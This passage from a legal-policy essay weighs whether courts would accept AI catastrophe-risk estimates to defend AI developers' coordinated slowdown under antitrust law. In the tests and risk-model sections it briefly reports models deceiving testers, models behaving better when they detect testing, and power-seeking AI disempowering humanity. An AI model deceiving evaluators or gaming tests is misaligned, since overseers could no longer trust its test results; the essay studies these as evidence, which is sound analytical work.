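The formula does not give the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. If Giddings and Mangano had been wrong about white dwarfs, the collider would probably still have been harmless, because black holes might not have formed or might have evaporated. Someone has to estimate that probability, usually without much evidence. Several independent safety arguments also provide more assurance than one, because all of them would have to fail for the disaster to happen.

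In a competition case, the formula would help the developers challenge a plaintiff's calculation that joint testing makes the danger negligible, but it would hurt them if they claimed a very small benefit of their own. If they calculate that the contract reduces the chance of disaster by one in 100,000, a small mistake in their model could exceed that benefit and even hide an increase in risk.

### Break-even analysis

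American agencies must usually compare the costs and benefits of an expensive regulation before they issue it. When they can measure the costs but not the benefits, they sometimes use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. The White House budget office recommended the method in its 2003 guidance to agencies. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, by asking how many attacks of a given size a rule would have to prevent.

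If a restriction costs C and a catastrophe would cost L, the restriction breaks even when it reduces the chance of the catastrophe by C / L. Suppose the six-month slowdown costs customers $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The contract is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 5,000.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss, L. US agencies value a life at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion, and the slowdown would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by roughly one in 220,000. But economists derived the $13 million figure from what people pay to avoid small individual risks, and nobody knows whether it makes sense for a whole population. If a European tribunal counted only the benefit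 to the developers' customers, L would be smaller and the required reduction larger.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who led the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, defended the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). The method shows an agency which missing fact matters, which sometimes makes the answer obvious. If a rule needs to save only two lives a year to justify its cost, and similar rules have saved hundreds, the agency doesn't need a precise forecast. Sunstein accepts that the agency must know something about the likely benefit, such as a minimum or the results of a comparable rule, or else it is guessing whether the benefit reaches the threshold.

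Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that agencies should put a number on every cost and benefit, even if the data are poor, and publish their reasons. The estimates should then improve over time as other people criticise and revise them. An agency that says an unmeasured benefit is large enough to justify a regulation has already implied that the benefit exceeds some figure. The objection is that an invented number can look more reliable than it is, especially once later regulations have copied it.

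Masur and Posner's process also needs time and repeated decisions. An agency issues many rules about air pollution and can revise its estimates over time, but a court may hear only one case about an AI slowdown and must decide it then.

Break-even analysis would still be useful to a competition tribunal that weighs benefits against harms. The tribunal would not have to choose between experts who put the change in risk at one in 100 and one in 1,000, because both figures are above the break-even figure of one in 5,000. But if other equally qualified experts said one in a million, or thought the contract made things worse, the analysis would not help the tribunal decide. The European Commission had a much easier decision on washing machines, because the uncertainty there was mostly about the price of pollution.

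### Bank mergers

American law already requires the Federal Reserve Board, which must approve most large bank mergers, to consider the risk of a rare disaster when it reviews one. The Board has long considered a merger's effect on competition, along with matters such as the banks' management and finances. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, it must also consider how far a merger would lead to "greater or more concentrated risks" to the stability of the country's banking or financial system.

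The Board explained its method in 2012, when it allowed Capital One to buy the online bank ING Direct. It considers the merged bank's size, complexity and foreign business, how closely other financial firms are tied to it, whether customers could find the same services elsewhere, and how hard the bank would be to wind up. It then decides whether the bank's failure would probably do material damage to the broader economy.

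Under this method, the Board assesses what the bank's failure would do and how the merger changes that, mostly without asking how likely failure is. It considers likelihood mainly when it reviews the bank's finances and management. To save effort, it has presumed that a merger raises no serious concern about stability if the target has less than $10 billion in assets or the merged bank would have less than $100 billion.

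In April 2025 the Board approved Capital One's purchase of Discover, another credit card company, which created a bank with about $640 billion in assets. A bank that large could do a lot of damage if it failed, but both companies mainly lent to ordinary consumers and took their deposits, and they did relatively little business abroad. The Board concluded that the risk to financial stability was not a reason to refuse the purchase.

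Critics say the factor has had little effect. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress complained in 2020 that regulators had not used it to block a merger. In June 2021 the Board let the parent of Silicon Valley Bank buy Boston Private, a much smaller bank. Less than two years later Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared the panic would spread. The purchase did not cause the collapse, but the episode suggests that even experienced regulators, with detailed accounts and many past bank failures to study, can underestimate the damage a failure would do.

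An authority could adapt the Board's list to a merger of AI developers. It could ask how many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the merged firm's models, whether they could switch suppliers quickly, and whether anyone could shut down a faulty model. It could investigate all of these without predicting when a model will fail. However, an ordinary competition authority could use the answers only as evidence about competition. The Board considers stability in bank mergers because Congress listed it as a separate factor. The Justice Department, which reviews the same mergers under antitrust law, has no such instruction.

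### Statutes and deference

The methods described above depend on statutes that require someone to prevent a danger. Wright could accept a low probability of harm because the Clean Air Act uses the word "endanger". He pointed out that another section of the Act required an actual "adverse effect", and thought the EPA would have needed proof of harm there. Stevens took his test of significant risk from a workplace safety statute. The Sherman Act has no comparable wording, and in the engineers' case the Supreme Court refused to read an exception for dangerous products into it.

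The standard that courts use to review agencies' decisions also helped the agencies. The judges in *Ethyl* had to decide only whether the EPA's conclusion had a rational basis, not whether lead in petrol was harming children. Chief Judge Bazelon, one of the five in the majority, thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence at all. Judge Leventhal, who described the judges' role as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no," replied that they must learn enough to tell whether an agency is being unreasonable.

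American courts have since become less willing to defer to agencies about what a statute means, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Courts still give agencies considerable room on scientific and technical questions, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially when they review agencies' environmental studies. European courts are similarly cautious about substituting their own judgment for that of the EU institutions on complex scientific questions.

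The four developers would get no such deference. In an antitrust trial, a judge or jury decides whether their evidence is convincing. If the FTC brings the case before its own judge, deference to the FTC can work against them on appeal, as it did against the Indiana dentists.

Only four American companies made the lead additive in the 1970s, and all four challenged the EPA's order. The EPA won by one vote, even with a precautionary statute and a deferential standard of review. Suppose the companies had instead agreed to make the same cuts to protect children's health, and their customers had sued. The companies would have had the same studies of dust and blood as the EPA. But without that statute or that deference, they would first have had to persuade an antitrust court that it could consider the danger at all, and then that the danger was real.

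## Would estimates of AI risk be admitted and believed?

The four AI developers would have no evidence comparable to the studies of lead in dust and blood, so they would have to rely on tests of models less capable than the ones they fear, records of much smaller accidents, and probabilities that researchers obtained mostly by asking people for their opinions. A European tribunal could decide how much to believe this evidence, but an American federal judge must first decide whether experts may present it.

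A ruling that excludes the developers' experts could end the case, because disagreement between experts can get the developers past summary judgment only if the judge lets their experts testify.

### The American rule on experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families said that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert evidence is reliable and relevant before a jury hears it. It suggested that they consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether any standards control the method's use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A judge can admit evidence that does badly on one of these criteria, and in 1999 the Court said that judges should apply them flexibly to experts who rely on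 experience instead of science.

The evidence must also "fit" a question in dispute. The Court gave the example that proof of a full moon on a certain night helps to decide whether the night was dark, but not whether somebody was behaving irrationally.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains most of these ideas. As amended in 2023, it requires whoever calls an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, 2023). According to JD Supra's *Return of the Gatekeepers* (2023), the committee behind the amendment thought that "many courts" had been applying the rule incorrectly by leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts, when the judge should have decided that first.

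The amendment also requires the expert's opinion to stay within what the method can support. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that a presidential science adviser had pressed the rule-makers about forensic witnesses who overstated their results. An AI expert could likewise overstate a survey by testifying that "the chance is 5 percent" when the survey found only that half the researchers who answered put the chance at 5 percent or more.

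Rule 702 allows an estimate to be admitted if its method is more likely than not reliable, even if the disaster itself is unlikely. A judge could admit a sound calculation that the chance of disaster is one in a million, but would have to exclude an estimate of 90 percent if its method was probably unreliable.

Judges are usually less strict about admitting evidence when they decide a case without a jury, since they can hear doubtful evidence and then give it little weight. In a jury trial, the developers also face a rule that lets the judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A plaintiff could argue that jurors who hear that everyone they know might die will stop considering software prices.

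### Tests and accidents

Developers publish "system cards", reports on how a new model behaved in tests, including tests for deception and for help with weapons. American courts would admit these test results more readily than other AI evidence, because a tester can describe the task, run it hundreds of times and count the results, and somebody else can repeat it.

Showing that the results fit the question is much harder. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions one study in which models kept up a deception 85 percent of the time and another in which they recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. We cannot tell from the deception figure when a model would start deceiving people in ordinary use. The simulations resembled a confrontation between two powers around 1960, and nobody knows how far a real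 government would follow a model's advice.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had worked with, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The studies were real science, but the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and their opinion. An expert who relied only on a deception test to predict that AI will kill most people would be open to the same objection. The expert could safely say that current models sometimes deceive their testers and that the testers have not found a reliable way to prevent it.

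The plaintiffs would also point out that the developers designed many of these tests and chose which results to publish. The plaintiffs could demand the unpublished results before trial. Reassuring results are also weaker evidence because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Accidents and crimes are easier for a judge to understand than tests. AI already helps people commit fraud, so nobody has to predict whether it will. But courts would have trouble inferring the risk of a catastrophe from these cases. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend. Even if there were one, it would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, and it would describe today's systems, while the worry is about later ones.

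*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the method used to estimate asteroid risk does not work for AI. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one happens because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does. The paper argues that nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technology and government.

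### Reviews by panels of scientists

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, collects research on the dangers of advanced AI. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes the evidence for each danger and where scientists disagree, but does not estimate the overall chance of catastrophe.

In an American trial, an expert could rely on such a review and read parts of it to the jury if the judge accepted it as a reliable authority. It would be good evidence that a danger has scientific support, which is roughly what the EU court asked for when it upheld the ban on antibiotics in animal feed. It would be weaker evidence of how large the danger is. A judge could reject its conclusions if the studies it relied on were poor, as Judge Getzendanner did with the New Zealand report on chiropractic.

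*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, accepts that opinions vary on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and claims only that some scenarios are difficult to dismiss. A cautious witness would probably say much the same, and would be hard to cross-examine.

### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The survey team emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. They offered $50 and described the subject vaguely so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to respond. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

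Each person answered one of three questions about the worst outcome. The broadest question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. The median was also 5 percent when the question covered only the next 100 years. It was 10 percent when the question was about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI.

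A cross-examiner could easily challenge these answers. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently affected the answers more than logic did. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked.

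The low response rate is less damaging than it looks, because it is normal for a survey of this size, and Grace and colleagues did not find any large effect when they checked whether the people who replied were unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in 2025 by the survey's leader, defends the survey's methods against what it calls misunderstandings. Selection can still matter a great deal when nobody controls for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at an event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a mean estimate of about 50 percent. The audience had chosen to come, but the wording was also a little different and AI had improved since the survey.

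American courts regularly admit surveys when the question is what people think, for example whether shoppers confuse two brands. A survey of AI researchers is equally good evidence of what they think, but the developers would want to use it as evidence of what will happen, and nobody knows its error rate for that purpose. The respondents may also lack relevant expertise. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many of the specialists knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

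### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to get better answers by having 169 people debate each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others.

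The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Among the experts, a quarter said 0.25 percent or less and another quarter said 12 percent or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking for support for what they already believed. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were especially worried about AI and people who were especially sceptical. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that they did not converge either. The answer to one of the best questions that would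 soon be settled was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them.

The same groups disagreed much less about a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A tribunal might therefore find more agreement if it asked about serious harm in general, though a forecast over a thousand years would be of little use in a competition case.

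The tournament has an advantage over a survey because some of its predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate.

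This is the kind of error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*, but it covers only short-term questions. The developers could argue that the worried specialists understood AI better than the superforecasters, because they predicted its progress more accurately. That would be hard to argue, because the institute found that people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about catastrophes in 2100 than people who did badly. The organisers could not check the answers about 2100 against outcomes, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use to challenge the estimates before a jury.

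### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world where AI can match or beat the best humans by 2030 and one where AI is still only a capable assistant. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports answers about a much smaller disaster.

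For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

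| Who answered | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute), slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
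| The same experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | 1% |
| The same experts, no scenario given | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. The 21.5 percent in the last row is much higher than the 1 percent for the same year, but it includes outcomes as small as a financial loss of $100 billion. At the value American agencies place on a life, a million deaths would be a loss about 130 times as large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have imagined different harms. They also warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. An expert witness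 who used the figures would have to repeat that warning or be cross-examined about it.

A witness could also misread these surveys innocently. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its panel in 2025, its report presented the answer to one question as an ordinary probability, although the question had asked panellists to predict other people's views. The institute corrected the report after a reader noticed the mistake, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

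Forecasts of when capable AI will arrive are a separate kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in 2026 when AI would outperform strong professionals in every job that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. An early date might make a catastrophe more urgent, but it doesn't make one likely, since a very capable AI could be safe. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues got 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

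The new surveys seem to give the developers estimates of how the risk changes, which are more useful to them than an estimate of the risk alone. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues also asked about the danger that racing developers will release unsafe systems. The estimated chance of catastrophe from this fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

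Neither comparison fits the contract. The slow and rapid worlds differ by far more than six months of one country's research. Experts considering pragmatic efforts could each have imagined different ones, and the question did not mention an agreement among four companies. A judge applying *Daubert* could reasonably admit both surveys as evidence of whether a danger exists but exclude them as evidence of whether the contract reduces it.

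### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 considered the chance that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave probabilities for whether people could build AI with the necessary abilities by then (65 percent), whether they would have strong reasons to (80 percent), whether safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive (40 percent), whether some of these systems would seek power in harmful ways (65 percent), whether this would go as far as disempowering everyone (40 percent), and whether that would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

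0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent.

A model like this is more useful in court than a bare number, because each side can challenge a particular step with evidence. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. An expert could reasonably raise each of the first five figures by ten percentage points, which would bring the estimate to 12 percent. Carlsmith himself later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

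The method of combining estimates matters just as much. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, treated each step as a range instead of a single figure and calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent, for a contest whose organisers were thinking of 7 to 35 percent. Readers disputed the kind of average behind this result. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 25 percent, the ordinary average is about 12.6 percent, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is about 1.6 percent. Both are respectable averages, and specialists disagree about which to use here. A judge would have trouble finding that an expert had reliably applied a reliable method if an equally qualified expert could get an answer eight times as large from the same opinions.

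### Too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep all estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI out of public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a trustworthy theory, and extinction from AI has neither. That makes the estimates guesses, or what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record is normally a reason to trust a forecaster's guesses, but they argue that no record could show who is good at predicting extinction.

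One example involves two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates small risks, but detecting this would take around a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. The usual scoring methods also heavily penalize forecasters who call something impossible if it then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

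They add that people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different complaint that people sometimes confuse with theirs. According to a summary of his *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he thinks common models exaggerate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing the risk, rather than its probability. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century. On average it will then last another four centuries. If we reduce this century's risk to 19 percent and change nothing afterwards, the average rises to 4.05 centuries,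 a gain of five years. That is worth a lot, but it is far less than the millions of years that people often put into such calculations. In a competition case, his argument would affect the size of the loss in a break-even analysis, and only if the tribunal counted future generations.

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman discloses working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Numbers let people see who predicted AI progress well, and they can be combined with other tools such as written scenarios. People can also find the source of a disagreement more easily when they say "2 percent" and "20 percent" than when they say "unlikely" and "a real concern".

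A common reply to people who reject numerical estimates of AI risk is that a decision implies an estimate anyway. An official who does nothing has in effect decided that the risk is too small to justify the cost of acting. Masur and Posner make the same point about agencies that refuse to quantify a benefit.

A court's ruling need not imply a number in the same way, because a judge can rule against the developers for lack of proof without finding that the danger is below any particular figure. The reply works better once a court balances harm against benefit, because a judge who then upheld the slowdown would be accepting, on the figures used earlier, that it lowers the risk by at least one in 5,000.

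Another reply, which a reader posted under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that the uncertainty applies to the essay's own claims too. The essay says that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know this. A plaintiff who relied on the essay would face the same objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a guess. The four developers' contract falls between these cases, because it is a private decision but the developers want a court to make their customers bear the cost.

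### How much of the number is evidence?

Lohn suggests asking experts for more than a probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share among the sides you know. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six could. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour. The higher one is Plausibility, meaning whatever the evidence against has not ruled out, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

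Two experts can say "25 percent" and mean very different things. One may think a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe, three quarters points away from it, and nothing is unknown. The other may assign 0.1 percent to evidence for it, 0.3 percent to evidence against it and 99.6 percent to ignorance, which gives the same one-to-three ratio. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk.

This distinction is useful in court because a party with the burden of proof needs evidence in its favour, not just a lack of evidence against it. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask the second expert how much of the 25 percent rests on evidence, and the expert, if honest, would answer that almost none of it does.

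### What the executives said

The heads of several AI companies have warned about the technology for years. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" (reproduced in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

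American rules of evidence treat these warnings differently depending on who uses them. A party generally cannot prove a fact by repeating what somebody said outside court, but it can use its opponent's own statements. An enforcer trying to block a merger between two developers could therefore quote their chief executives on the dangers of AI. The developers could not simply offer their own speeches as proof of the danger, but they could use them to show what they believed at the time, which would help against an accusation of pretext. Altman's 2015 warning would be especially useful for this, as Steve Jobs's 2007 letter was for Apple.

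If an executive testified that the next models might kill people, the court would probably treat this as expert opinion and apply Rule 702. Many executives know the subject well, but they have an obvious interest in winning.

Some warnings help both sides. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Anthropic as saying that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that competitive races could lead companies to release untrustworthy systems. The developers would quote this to explain why they needed a truce. The plaintiffs would ask why six months should be enough for a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and would add that the engineers lost their case after also blaming competition for danger.

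Actions that lose a company money are better evidence of its sincerity than speeches. Forecasters on the institute's panel took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level. A court might find the decision persuasive, since companies do not usually give up sales for the sake of appearances. But the decision also shows that a developer can hold back a model without an agreement with its rivals.

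### European courts

EU courts have no equivalent of Rule 702. Under their principle of free evaluation, they can consider almost any evidence and mainly judge how credible it is. When they assess a document, they ask who wrote it, in what circumstances and for whom, and whether its contents seem sound. A risk assessment that a developer's staff sent to its board before anyone proposed the contract would do well by these criteria, and better than one an expert wrote for the trial, however impressive the expert's mathematics.

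A European judge would therefore probably admit the surveys. But the developers must still prove all four conditions of the exemption, and a court can admit a survey and then give it no weight. The British judges who wanted "robust and cogent" evidence from Visa and Mastercard would probably have accepted the 5 percent figure as evidence of what researchers believe, but asked for more evidence of the risk itself. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal often includes an economist and can question the two sides' experts together. It might be better able than a jury to find out why two forecasts differ, though four months of discussion between forecasters did not settle much.

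### What the developers could prove

The developers could probably prove that current models sometimes deceive people or show dangerous abilities in tests. They could also prove that many qualified people take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Together with the tests and the scientific reviews, the survey should be enough for a tribunal to find that AI more likely than not poses a credible risk of catastrophe. A risk is "credible" here if it has scientific support and nobody has ruled it out.

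Estimates of AI risk might also persuade a tribunal that AI will cause some serious accident. Experts and superforecasters both think it more likely than not that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, although the public puts the chance at only 35 percent. But the experts' answers imply a chance of only about 16 percent by 2031. An accident of that size also would not justify stopping the whole industry's largest models.

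No tribunal should find that a catastrophe on the scale of mass death will probably happen, since even assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 10 percent. The developers also could not prove that the risk is 3, 5 or 10 percent, because the evidence gives no good reason to prefer any of these figures to the others.

A minimum would be easier to defend than an exact figure. Although the superforecasters were the most sceptical group in the tournament, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was nearly four in a thousand. This is above the one in a thousand that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. A judge could cite this to find that the risk is at least that high. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can tell a forecaster who is right about such a risk from one who exaggerates it a thousandfold, and an appeal court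 might agree. Even if the appeal court rejected that objection, the finding would concern the danger from AI as a whole, and the developers would still need separate evidence of how much of that danger their contract removes.

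## Could a coordinated slowdown be defended on the evidence?

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction. Unlike the four developers in the example, these companies are not known to have signed a contract to slow down.

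### The subscribers' case

The subscribers say that most of the coordination happened in public on September 12. That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Huamani reported that the subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

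Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk. Amodei's request is weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company would want permission before discussing anything sensitive with its rivals. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the subscribers, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing tests and security without discussing how fast to build.

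According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions worth less. They sued six days after the essay, so they would struggle to show that any product had already arrived late. That weakens their claim for damages, but a court can grant an injunction against a loss that is only threatened.

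Stan notes that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The subscribers also accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with a joint restraint, which they call a "shortcut". The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment the day after the filing. Defendants in such cases usually first move to dismiss, and the obvious ground here is that four executives agreed with an essay but made no agreement with each other.

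### Did they agree to anything?

Companies do not violate section 1 by reaching the same conclusion independently. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough.

An agreement does not have to be secret or written, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court held that there was an agreement if the distributors knew that the plan called for joint action and then took part. Every rival could likewise see from Amodei's essay what the others were being asked to do. But the distributors changed their terms after getting the letter, and the subscribers would have to show that the AI companies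 slowed down, or at least committed to doing so.

Public remarks have been enough to start a case before. Passengers accused the largest American airlines of using public comments about "capacity discipline" to tell one another that they would limit the number of seats. A federal judge in Washington let that lawsuit go ahead in 2016.

The companies could also argue that they were lobbying. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that rivals may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. This would protect much of the July statement, which called on the government to support a global slowdown, but not a private arrangement that starts before the government answers. The subscribers therefore emphasise Altman's remark about not waiting.

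The companies can deny that they agreed and argue in the alternative that any agreement was justified, but the two defences need conflicting evidence. If their executives testify that nobody promised anything, the companies will struggle to persuade a jury that a joint restraint made people safer. The four developers in the example cannot deny their agreement, so their only defence would be that it was justified.

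### Would the court hear the evidence?

How companies arrange a pause affects whether a court will consider its benefits. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops certain work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The table uses Felstead's legal analysis to compare four ways to implement this scheme.

| Design | Who makes a developer stop | Risk under section 1 | Who considers the safety evidence |
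|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | The developer |
| Pausing agreement | Rivals who have promised one another to stop | High, possibly per se | Perhaps nobody |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor whom every developer hires separately | Lower, but still substantial | Possibly a court, under the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The government | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | The legislature |

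A pause carries the least legal risk for the companies if they promise one another nothing. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for quitting all make a pause more likely to work, but also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The fixed term and outside auditor in the example contract would make it easy to enforce, but would also make the agreement easy for a plaintiff to prove.

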